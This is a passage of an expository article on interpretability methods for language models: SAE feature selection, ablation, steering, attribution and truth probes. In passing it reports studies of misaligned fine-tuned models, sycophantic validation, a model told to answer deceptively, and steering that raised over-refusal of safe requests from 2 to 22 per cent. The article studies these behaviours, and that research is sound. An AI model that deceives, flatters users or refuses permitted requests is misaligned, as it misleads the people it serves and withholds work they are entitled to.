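Guo and colleagues use the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. With five models per group, no feature could pass at the 5 per cent level unless at least 2,601 of the 16,384 features separated the groups perfectly. Fine-tuning might change that many features, but most of them would probably have little to do with the behaviour.

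Comparing the largest real score with the largest score from each reassignment is more promising because it also uses the size of the difference. With five models per group, the top feature in the whole dictionary can reach a corrected p-value of 0.008 if its score exceeds the highest score of any feature in every other assignment, except the one that swaps the two groups.

Another option is to test fewer features, as Enkhbayar did by testing only the 512 most active. Selecting features by activity does not use the outcome, so it does not bias the later tests, and testing fewer would reduce the number of models per group needed for the Bonferroni correction from 11 to nine. But it also discards rarely active features, which may include those for a rare behaviour.

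## Does a feature that predicts the outcome also cause it?

Comparing responses within a condition can remove a confound, but the result is still a correlation. Researchers have to intervene on a feature to find out whether the model uses it to produce an outcome.

### Ablation, steering and activation patching

Let h be the activation at some layer and token, and let d be a direction of length 1. Ablation and steering replace h with h′, where α sets the steering strength:

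ablation: h′ = h − (h · d)d

steering: h′ = h + αd

Researchers usually ablate a dictionary feature by subtracting fd, where f is the feature's strength and d is its direction. If the feature is inactive on a token, there is nothing to subtract.

Activation patching doesn't require a direction. A researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and measures how far the second output moves towards the first. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, did this with GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, on prompts such as "When Mary and Tom went to the store, Tom gave a book to". The correct next word is "Mary". The outcome is the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its score for the other name. Munigety changed the names between the two prompts and expressed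 the effect of each copied activation as a share of the gap between the runs:

recovery = (difference after patching − difference in run 2) / (difference in run 1 − difference in run 2)

A recovery of 1 means the copied activation was enough to reproduce the first run's preference. Copying the output of one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) in layer 9 gave a recovery of 1.02. Copying the output of a head in layer 10 gave −0.54, which means it reduced the preference for the correct name.

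Steering tests whether a feature is sufficient for an outcome, meaning that raising the feature produces the outcome. Ablation tests whether the feature is necessary, meaning that the outcome disappears without it. A feature can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two features is active. Steering with either one causes refusals, but ablating one has no effect while the other remains active. A feature for English text might be necessary for refusing English requests, but raising it would not cause refusals.

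### Random controls and coherent output

Almost any large change to the activations will disturb a model, so researchers compare a candidate's effect with that of random directions or features. In *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), for instance, ablating features chosen only for their alignment with a truth probe flipped 6 per cent of a model's true/false answers, while ablating the same number of random features flipped 1 per cent.

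The control ablation should also change the activations by as much as the ablation being tested. Most dictionary features are inactive on any given token, so ablating a few at random may leave the activations unchanged, and almost any active feature would look important by comparison.

Researchers also need to check that the responses still make sense. A model that produces gibberish neither refuses nor lies, so steering that breaks the model can reduce either behaviour without affecting its cause. This is why the persona study limited incoherent responses.

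The software used to intervene on a model can itself make responses incoherent. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops more often when run with a common intervention tool than when run with the same weights in ordinary software. They therefore used the intervention tool to generate responses both with and without the intervention.

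### Information that a model contains but does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could still distinguish past from present tense in the activations of encoders trained on this version, with 78 to 83 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For encoders trained on an equally large sample of ordinary data, accuracy was 80 to 83 per cent.

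Much of this information seems to have come from the encoders' word embeddings, which were pretrained on other text. When the researchers started from random embeddings and trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy for tense was only 60 to 63 per cent. A network can therefore keep information that its current task doesn't require. But the researchers did not intervene on the activations, so they did not directly test which information the encoders used.

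Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, added an intervention. They trained a linear probe to read a grammatical property from BERT's activations, then removed the directions it used. They repeated this with new probes until one did little better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the correct word, and compared this with its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions. With nothing removed, BERT was correct 94 per cent of the time.

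| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy without the property | BERT's accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine-grained | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
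| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The first row shows why the random control matters. Removing grammatical relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 percentage points, but removing 738 random directions lowered it by 82, because that is nearly all of BERT's 768 dimensions. Phrase boundaries give the clearest evidence that a model can contain information without using it, since probes detect them easily but removing them did not reduce BERT's accuracy. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

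Across the six properties, they found almost no relation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal (rank correlation 0.09, p = 0.87). However, raw probe accuracies are hard to compare, since always guessing the most common label scores 86 per cent for named entities and 11 per cent for grammatical relations. If we measure each probe's gain over that guess, the rank correlation with BERT's drop in accuracy is 0.77. Six properties are too few to establish either result, and BERT's drop in accuracy also grows with the number of directions removed.

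Removing a property can also remove anything correlated with it, so an ablation can be confounded too. To check for this, Elazar and colleagues gave the removed property's labels back to BERT as a separate input and retrained its final layer. Accuracy returned to at least 92 per cent for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74 per cent, probably because the ablation had removed other useful information as well.

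### Do more selective features have larger effects?

Munigety also tested dictionary features. He trained an SAE with 1,024 features on 2,000 of the name prompts and selected ten features that each responded to one name. A feature's selectivity ratio is its mean activation when its name is the correct answer, divided by its mean activation when that name is the wrong answer. Munigety ablated each feature and measured how much the logit difference fell on prompts where the feature's name was correct.

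| Feature's name | Selectivity ratio | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sid | 321.5 | 0.34 |
| Eve | 165.2 | 0.30 |
| Adam | 80.2 | 0.52 |
| Jane | 18.8 | 1.16 |
| James | 14.2 | 0.64 |
| Carol | 13.9 | 0.60 |
| David | 11.3 | 0.56 |
| Tom | 10.4 | 1.01 |
| Mary | 8.8 | 0.97 |
| Dan | 5.3 | 0.41 |

The correlation between the two columns is −0.56, which would mean that more selective features tend to have smaller effects. But with only ten features, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.88 to +0.11. The result also depends on the top three rows; without them, the correlation is +0.49. The ratio is unstable too, because it becomes very large when a feature barely activates on the wrong name.

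Removing any one of the ten features reduced the logit difference, which was about 3.8 before ablation, by between 8 and 31 per cent. Results on prompts about other names hardly changed, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. The features were therefore causally relevant, but their selectivity was a poor predictor of the size of their effects.

The effects also depended on how the prompts were worded. When Munigety rephrased them, the features remained strongly active, but the average effect of ablating them fell from 0.89 to 0.42. So a feature can remain a good detector in a new condition while losing much of its influence on the output.

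Aamir and Bin Adil report a closer link between prediction and causation. They studied capitulation, in which a model gives a correct answer and then switches to a wrong one because the user objects. For each model, they computed the difference in activations between cases where it gave in and cases where it held firm on the same question. They then ablated the direction given by this difference at every layer.

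| Model | AUROC of the direction | Change in capitulation rate (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | below 0.70 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Only the direction with the highest AUROC had a clear effect, so the researchers conclude that probe quality predicts causal relevance. Three models provide only weak evidence for this. The interval for Qwen2.5-1.5B includes −4.8, so the effect of its direction could be just as large. Even in Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation prevented only about a quarter of the capitulations.

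### Matched features that never activate

Nobody knows for certain which features a real model uses, so Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, built a toy model with known features. The model compresses 32 inputs into eight dimensions and represents 22 of them well. Bal trained SAEs on it, matched each of the 22 inputs to the dictionary feature with the most similar direction, and ablated that feature.

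In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 matched features never activated when the input was present, so ablating them changed nothing. The same was true of 17 of the 22 in an SAE that Bal had deliberately degraded by allowing too many features to be active at once.

The second figure overstates the problem because most of those 17 were poor matches. Their cosine similarity, which measures how closely two directions align, was below the 0.90 that Bal requires for a match. When Bal retrained both SAEs with tighter control of randomness, 18 features in the degraded SAE met that threshold, and 3 of them were inert. The good SAE again had 2 inert features out of 22.

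The toy model's geometry explains the two inert features in the good SAE. The model stored some pairs of inputs as opposite ends of a single direction. The SAE learned one dictionary feature for each such direction, and a dictionary feature can activate only towards one end. Bal's matching ignored the sign, so the same dictionary feature counted as a nearly perfect match for both inputs.

Ablating such a feature had no effect on the input at the opposite end. But steering in the reverse direction raised that input's output 203 times as much as the average of the others in one case, and 310 times as much in the other. Steering along a direction can therefore change an outcome strongly even when the dictionary feature with that direction is never active for that outcome.

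Bal's result is more relevant to matching features by direction than to ranking them by activation, because a feature that never activates when a concept is present would not rank high by activation difference. Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small with 83 concepts and a looser standard for a match. Seven concepts had a matching feature, and one of those features was inert.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

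If activations reveal why a model behaves as it does, reading them should help predict what would change its behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Would this change your answer?* with a system called CHIVE. In CHIVE, an AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model's responses to real user prompts, then edits the prompts to find the cause.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function with parameters named "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

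The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurred. A claim counted as true if the edit had moved the rate by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it had moved it by at most 15. Another agent, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true. It always saw the transcript, and in some runs it could also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the model's activations:

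| Information available | AUROC on 1,294 claims |
|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about activations | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words | 0.808 |
| SAE, which lists the most active features with their labels | 0.812 |

None of the tools helped, even with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, or with different numbers of tool calls or tokens examined. GPT-5.5 also gained nothing from them. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worse with two of the tools, and its AUROC fell from 0.793 to 0.654 when it used the natural-language autoencoder.

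The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt to be edited and the behaviour, but the agent could already see these in the transcript. The agent needed the causal link between them, which was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for only three of the 479 claims where the edit did change the behaviour.

Some of the autoencoder's descriptions were misleading. In one case, a model filled in the name of a Twitch channel, "xqc", that the user had not mentioned. The model had copied a default value from elsewhere in the prompt, and changing that value eliminated the behaviour. The descriptions had suggested that the model was thinking of famous streamers.

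This test may understate the tools' value. The agent could read activations but not change them, because steering or patching would have come close to running the experiment the agent was supposed to predict. Nobody knows how much better a perfect tool could have done. Karvonen and colleagues add, in a summary on Anthropic's alignment science blog, that most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, and that more sophisticated behaviour might have clearer internal representations.

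They also point out that investigators often use these tools to ask what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something. The answer can be useful even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit. The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. In those models, the activations often contain concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt.

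Still, the researchers consider the result discouraging for harder cases and recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as "only suggestive". Whether researchers list the active features in one transcript or rank features across many responses, they have to infer a cause from what occurs together.

### How interventions can mislead

An intervention can put a model into a state it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) finds that many common methods push activations outside their natural range, and notes that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. The model may then produce the expected answer through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

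Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted pathways in four models to see whether researchers could detect them. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt, but an intervention could activate them. Repeating each intervention with the pathways switched off showed whether its success depended on them.

Measuring how far an intervention moved the activations from nearby natural ones did not reveal the problem. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two such distance measures had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46, so interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than those that succeeded genuinely. A better test restricted later neurons to their usual ranges and checked whether the effect survived. This test worked well when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges, but was unreliable when only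 the combination of values was unusual.

Such failures seem rare in unmodified models, at least where this test can detect them. In GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their usual ranges. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 per cent on a verb-agreement task for one method, which searches for a direction that changes the answer. Liu and Chen had prevented this method from using the main directions that carry the real signal, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary steering.

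A control position can help rule out general disruption as the cause of an effect. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), interventions at two neighbouring token positions moved the activations about equally far from normal, but only those at one position markedly changed the model's stated confidence. General disruption is therefore unlikely to explain the change, though the intervention at that position could still have acted through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

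Redundancy creates the opposite error by making a real cause appear to have no effect. When Munigety ablated 15 name features at once, GPT-2 small still gave the correct name the higher logit on 98 per cent of prompts, and the average logit difference fell only from 3.71 to 3.33. The model evidently had other ways to identify the name. Ablating several candidates together can reveal some of this redundancy, but a researcher has to know which ones to combine.

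Steering results also depend on the layer and strength the researcher chooses. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B with dictionary features from different layers. In their examples, steering at early layers tended to produce chaotic text, steering at late layers had little effect, and steering at middle layers worked best. A coefficient of 2 was enough to make the model write about coffee, but they used 10 for a feature related to sadness and 15 for one related to hypothetical statements. A null result at one layer and strength is therefore weak evidence that a feature has no effect.

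Even when steering a feature changes the model's output, the feature's label may be wrong. An automatic system had labelled one feature in layer 29 "references to coffee", but Ronge and colleagues found that it also activated on "coffin". When they steered against the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote words such as "casket" instead of "coffin". The feature seems to respond to the letters "coff" rather than to coffee.

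## Do attribution scores select better than activation differences?

The ranking that decides which features to intervene on can use attribution, which combines activations with gradients. The gradients measure how the output would respond to a small change in each activation. Attribution takes little more compute than an activation difference, and there is some evidence that it selects features with larger effects.

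### From ablation to attribution

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start from an ablation. Take a prompt and a completion that shows the behaviour. Let L be the loss on that completion, which is minus the log of the probability the model gives it, and let h be the activation at one token of the prompt. For a feature with direction d, of length 1, the projection u = h · d measures how far the activation extends in that direction. Let ū be the average projection over a large set of prompts. If the feature helped to produce the completion, replacing u with ū should make the completion less likely and raise the loss by

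ΔL = L(ū) − L(u)

Computing this exactly takes a separate run of the model for each feature, so Dupre la Tour and Mossing treat the loss as a straight line near the current activation:

L(ū) ≈ L(u) + (g · d)(ū − u)

Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to h, so g · d is the slope of the loss along the feature's direction. Subtracting L(u) from both sides gives the attribution:

ΔL ≈ −(g · d)(u − ū)

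One backward pass gives g at every token, and computing each feature's score from g then takes little arithmetic. The researchers average each feature's score over the prompt's tokens.

For example, suppose a feature's projection u averages 0 and the loss is L = log(1 + e^(−u)), so a higher projection makes the completion more likely. The table compares the attribution with the true change in loss for four values of u.

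| Projection u | Probability of the completion | True change in loss | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.219 | −0.378 | 0.189 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.380 | −0.269 | 0.269 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.691 | −0.002 | 0.015 |

At a projection of 1, the attribution is −(−0.269)(1 − 0) = 0.269, which is too low but of the right order of magnitude. At 6, the feature has its largest true effect, but the attribution is almost zero because the completion is already nearly certain and a small change in the feature barely changes the loss. A ranking by attribution would put this case below the one with a projection of 0.5.

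Integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), reduces this error by averaging the gradient over several points between ū and u. With ten points, the estimate for the last row rises from 0.015 to 0.55, but this requires ten times as much computation.

### How large the errors are in practice

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found that saturation of this kind causes attribution to miss important parts of real models, especially in attention. They identified a second cause, cancellation. Suppose a component raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10 per cent, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. They recommend ranking components by attribution, then testing the top ones by intervening on them.

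Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution.

They propose checking each attribution against the next term in the approximation, which accounts for curvature. The attribution is unreliable if that term is large relative to it. In the example above, the ratio is 0.16 at a projection of 0.5, 0.37 at 1 and 3.0 at 6, so the check would correctly flag the last row. Adding the term improves the estimate at 1 from 0.269 to 0.367, close to the true 0.380. At 6, the corrected estimate is only 0.06, so a researcher would have to take several smaller steps or run the ablation.

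Most of these measurements are for attention heads and neurons. For dictionary features, *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) reports that attribution scores are generally quite accurate but sometimes too low, and that integrated gradients improves them significantly. Researchers can also learn a ranking by ablating different numbers of components during training and adjusting the scores to preserve the model's output. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses this method and outperforms both ordinary attribution and integrated gradients on a benchmark for locating the components behind a task.

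### Gradient and attribution

Some researchers rank features by the gradient alone. The feature in the first row of the table has the steepest gradient of the four, but ablating it changes nothing because it is already at its average value. Dupre la Tour and Mossing explain that ranking by gradient finds features that could cause a completion, while attribution finds features that did cause it, because it also requires the features to be active. They recommend computing attribution on completions that the model itself wrote, since its features can't have caused text it didn't write.

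The better score depends on the intervention. Steering by an amount α changes the loss by approximately α(g · d), however active the feature was before. Guo and colleagues tested this on 28 combinations of model and task, using the gradient to predict which feature from a list of candidates would have the largest effect per unit of steering. The prediction was correct in all 28 cases for steps of one standard deviation of the feature's typical variation, in 16 for steps as large as the feature's maximum activation, and in 5 for steps five times larger than that maximum. Random guessing would be correct in about 3. The gradient therefore predicts the best feature well for gentle steering, but not for the strong steering that researchers often use.

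### Attribution on paired completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied attribution to two kinds of misbehaviour. In the first case, a model had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of completions, each consisting of a misaligned and an aligned answer that the model gave to the same prompt. In the second case, a model sometimes endorsed a user's beliefs when it should not have, and they collected 148 pairs of undesirable and appropriate completions.

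They computed each feature's attribution for both completions in a pair, subtracted one from the other, and averaged over the pairs. The activations on the prompt are the same for both completions, so only the gradients differ. With g for the gradient of the loss on the misbehaving completion and g′ for the other, the difference at each token is

−[(g − g′) · d](u − ū)

They kept the 100 features with the largest attribution difference and steered with each one, subtracting it from the misaligned model and adding it to a separate aligned model. GPT-5 graded the responses. For comparison, they did the same with the top 100 features by activation difference between the misaligned model and the aligned one, as in OpenAI's earlier work on persona features. In both cases, more of the features chosen by attribution changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger, whether they steered towards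 the misbehaviour or away from it.

The same feature had the largest attribution difference in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53 per cent and undesirable validation by 40 per cent, more than any other selected feature. GPT-5 described the steered text as provocative and incendiary, so the researchers call this the "provocative" feature. It may have ranked first in both cases because the undesirable completions in both sets of pairs were more dramatic in tone. Attribution can pick up such a difference too, because it measures a feature's effect on the probability of the whole completion, including its style.

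These results show that attribution on paired completions is useful for finding features for steering. But they do not show how much of the improvement comes from attribution, because what was compared changed along with the score. The activation differences compared two models, whereas the attribution differences compared one model's completions of the same prompt. Activation differences might also have done better with paired completions.

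Dupre la Tour and Mossing credit the score for the improvement, because attribution estimates causal effects and an activation difference does not. They also expect activation differences to do even worse after broader fine-tuning. That is plausible, but this weakness comes from comparing two models and would not apply to activation differences within one model.

The missing comparison is selection by activation difference on the same 35 and 148 pairs. Activations on the prompt are the same within a pair, so a researcher would have to compute both scores on the completion tokens, then steer with the top 100 features from each. If attribution still did better, the advantage would be due to the score.

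### Comparing scores on the same data

Guo and colleagues come closest to comparing attribution scores with activation differences, although they studied ordinary tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers rather than misbehaviour. They used several rules to select up to ten features for each task, ablated each set on new prompts, and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. They calculated activation differences between the third of prompts on which the answer was most likely and the third on which it was least likely. The table gives the average effect in standard deviations and the number of model-task combinations in which the attribution set had the larger effect.

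| Selection rule | Average effect of ablation | Attribution had a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 1.07 | |
| Feature-importance test that allows for correlated features | 0.58 | 23 of 28 |
| Activation difference | 0.35 | 24 of 28 |
| Rank test | 0.14 | 28 of 28 |
| Correlation | 0.12 | 28 of 28 |
| Within-condition probe coefficient | 0.01 | 28 of 28 |

All the rules used the same tasks and models, so a design difference like OpenAI's can't explain the gap. The last row also shows that a within-condition score can select features with almost no effect. That probe used only the last token of each prompt, and the features it selected were probably inactive on most of the new prompts.

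The advantage over activation difference is less certain than it appears from the averages. Most of it comes from Gemma-2-9B, and for Gemma-2-2B the two rules had almost the same average effect. The overall difference is statistically significant on its own, but not after correcting for the five comparisons. Guo and colleagues also designed this comparison after seeing their other results.

The selection method also favours attribution. The attribution set was chosen to have the largest combined effect, so its features tend to push the answer in the same direction. The correlation, rank-test, activation-difference and probe rules ignored the sign, so their sets could mix features that raise the answer's probability with features that lower it, and these effects would partly cancel.

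Predictions for one feature at a time avoid this problem. The gradient-based prediction had the right sign for 91 to 97 per cent of the single-feature ablations that had any effect. Predictions from a probe had the right sign for only 17 to 35 per cent, but this counts a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe predicted no change whenever a feature was inactive on the last token.

Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, also compared two scores on the same prompts. They took reading-comprehension questions that Gemma 2 9B had answered correctly and ablated ten features per question. The model still gave the exact answer to 51 per cent of the questions when they ablated the features with the highest product of gradient and activation, and to 92 per cent when they ablated those with the highest mean activation. However, mean activation is a weaker baseline than activation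 difference, because a feature that is active on almost any text can rank high.

Some of attribution's advantage may come from leaving out inactive features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained probes to read the sentiment of film reviews from the dictionary features of GPT-2 small. They used attribution to estimate how much each feature contributed to a probe's output, then ablated features to measure how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. With a linear probe, attributions computed for each sentence had an average rank correlation of 0.41 with the size of these changes, compared with −0.27 for attributions averaged over many sentences. Among features active in the sentence, the correlations were 0.20 and 0.29, so the per-sentence attributions no longer had an advantage.

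These correlations are low partly because the attributions explain the probe's output, not the model's. Xie and Al-Moubayed also found that different attribution methods agreed much more closely with one another than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is weak evidence that a ranking is right.

### Which features behind a truth probe affect the answer?

*Decodability is Not Causality* examines the same gap between a probe and a model in more detail. The researchers gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. A truth probe on layer 20 separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. They then ranked the 16,384 features of an SAE for that layer both by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe's and by the average size of the gradient of the model's preference for "True" over "False".

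The two rankings shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap was between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 features. Chance would give less than one shared feature in the top 100, so the overlap is far more than chance, but most of the features the probe relied on were not among those the answer was most sensitive to.

The researchers then ablated sets of 16 features and measured how often the model's answer flipped and how far the probe's output moved. The shared set contains features that ranked high on both lists. For the activation-aware mask, they trained a weight for each feature so that as few features as possible would reproduce the probe's output. This favours features that are aligned with the probe and strongly active.

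| Features ablated | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Activation-aware mask | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared set | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Probe-aligned | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Gradient-only | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The model always gave a valid answer, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation for the flips.

This result partly supports probes. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour, and the 16 features in the mask had nearly the same effect. The researchers found those 16 features from the probe and the activations alone, without gradients. But a researcher who interpreted the probe from its most closely aligned features would mostly be looking at the wrong ones. Ablating the most closely aligned features flipped half as many answers as ablating the shared set, even though it removed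 more than twice as much of the activation.

None of the five sets used attribution as defined above, so the low figure for the gradient-only set is not evidence against attribution. The researchers ranked those features by gradient without multiplying by activation, and the set may therefore include barely active features, which left little to ablate. They suggest that the shared set did better because its features were both active and aligned with the probe, but neither of the two rankings accounted for activity, so the reason is unclear.

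The gap also narrowed when the researchers ranked features on half the statements and tested them on the other half. With 28 features, the shared set flipped 12.2 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 per cent for features that ranked high only for the probe.

In a sample of 800 statements, ablating the shared set changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the share of correct answers fell from 40 to 33 per cent. Features that simply make the model more likely to write "True" would produce the same pattern, so the flips do not show that the features represent truth.

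The experiment covers one model, one layer, one SAE and one task. The researchers also tried the method on a probe for cheating on coding problems in Qwen3-8B, but the SAE's reconstruction contained only 26 per cent of that probe's signal. When the probe read the original activations, ablating the most closely aligned features had almost no effect on its output.

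## How well does correlation work as a first screen before intervention?

Attribution may select features with larger effects than correlation does. But if a researcher plans to intervene on the shortlist anyway, correlation is good enough as long as it puts enough causally relevant features among the candidates the researcher has the resources to test.

Correlation is useful as a first screen because it takes little compute and needs no gradients. A researcher can reuse the recorded activations for any outcome scored later. The outcome can be anything that someone can score, including a human judgement or whether a robot completed its task.

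A confound also does less harm when a causal test follows. A feature that merely detects which model wrote the text takes up a place on the shortlist and wastes one test, but it should drop out when steering with it fails to change the behaviour. The causal test can't help if such detectors fill the shortlist and crowd out the features that do affect the behaviour.

### CorrSteer with and without the causal test

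CorrSteer, the steering method that Cho and colleagues built around Pearson correlation, has three steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions, usually 4,000. For each SAE feature, the researchers take the highest activation on the tokens that the model writes and correlate it with success, such as a correct answer or the refusal of a harmful request. In each layer, they select the feature with the highest positive correlation.
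2. They set each selected feature's steering strength to its mean activation on the successful responses.
3. They steer with each feature alone on separate validation questions and keep it only if the success rate is higher than without steering.

With 4,000 questions, the whole process took about nine minutes on a single graphics card, including the evaluation.

The latest version of the paper includes a correlation-only variant that skips the third step. The table gives percentage success rates for Gemma-2 2B, averaged over several random seeds. The last column uses features the researchers selected by mutual information instead.

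| Task | No steering | Correlation only | Correlation, then test | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 54.7 | 55.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 30.4 | 30.9 | 30.6 | 30.8 |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| BBQ, ambiguous (social bias) | 59.5 | 62.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| BBQ, unambiguous | 75.4 | 76.5 | 76.5 | 76.3 |
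| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 73.8 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| XSTest (telling safe from unsafe requests) | 86.4 | 87.0 | 86.5 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 54.4 | 40.3 | 53.1 | |

The causal test did not reliably raise the success rate. Correlation alone did better on five of the eight tasks, although the gap on unambiguous BBQ questions was only 0.05 points. On Llama-3.1 8B, the causally tested features did better on five of seven tasks, but by less than 0.4 points on four of them.

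The test was more useful for preventing damage. On GSM8K, the correlation-only scores had a standard deviation of 24 points across seeds, so steering must have badly harmed the model in at least one run. Steering with the tested features kept the score within 1.4 points of the unsteered model's. On all eight tasks in Gemma, the tested features had a lower side-effect ratio, which is the share of changed answers that changed for the worse.

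The number of features that pass the test measures how often a top-ranked feature helps by itself. In Llama, 24 of 31 features passed on MMLU but only 5 of 31 on MMLU-Pro. These counts are noisy because a feature passes with any improvement on the validation questions, and HarmBench had only about 12 such questions.

Correlation did slightly better than mutual information on six of the seven tasks that Cho and colleagues compared, but most of the differences are within the variation between seeds. It also beat a method based on Fisher information, which needs gradients, on all seven. The comparison with randomly chosen features is less informative, because steering with them lowered accuracy on MMLU to 28.7 per cent, close to guessing, even when the model could answer only A, B, C or D. Correlated features are evidently safer to amplify than random ones, but improving on the unsteered model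 is harder.

Much of the gain on MMLU may come from the format of the answers. Gemma often wrote something other than one of the four letters. In one run, restricting the unsteered model to those letters raised its accuracy from 52.2 to 55.4 per cent, about three quarters of the way to the 56.3 per cent achieved by steering. Cho and colleagues argue that format is not the main explanation, because steering kept 89 per cent of its benefit after they removed all the features labelled as formatting or code. But the remaining features, with labels such as medicine and mathematics, reached 55.1 per cent, slightly less than the restriction alone, so they too may have helped mainly by making the model answer with a letter.

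The gain on HarmBench has a similar problem. In a run that varied the steering strength, the standard strength raised refusals of harmful requests from 46 to 60 per cent, but it also raised refusals of safe requests from 2 to 22 per cent. The features seem to make the model refuse more in general. A higher success rate after amplifying a feature therefore doesn't show that the feature represents what the benchmark is meant to measure.

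### Screening by a small intervention

Some researchers screen features with an intervention that takes little compute. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to particular input from features that change the output. It uses the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix, to list the 20 tokens that the feature most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that are on this list.

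For the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and look at the next-token probabilities. Let p be the probability of the highest-ranked token on the list, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

P = (1 − r/V) · p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

This needs one short run per feature and no labelled data. In a sample of 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2 2B and 9B, few features had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were most common in early layers and high output scores in late ones. For example, a feature in layer 8 was active on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but steering with it had no effect until the model began to repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced coherent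 sentences about hair. Ranking features by the texts that activate them may therefore favour features that work poorly for steering.

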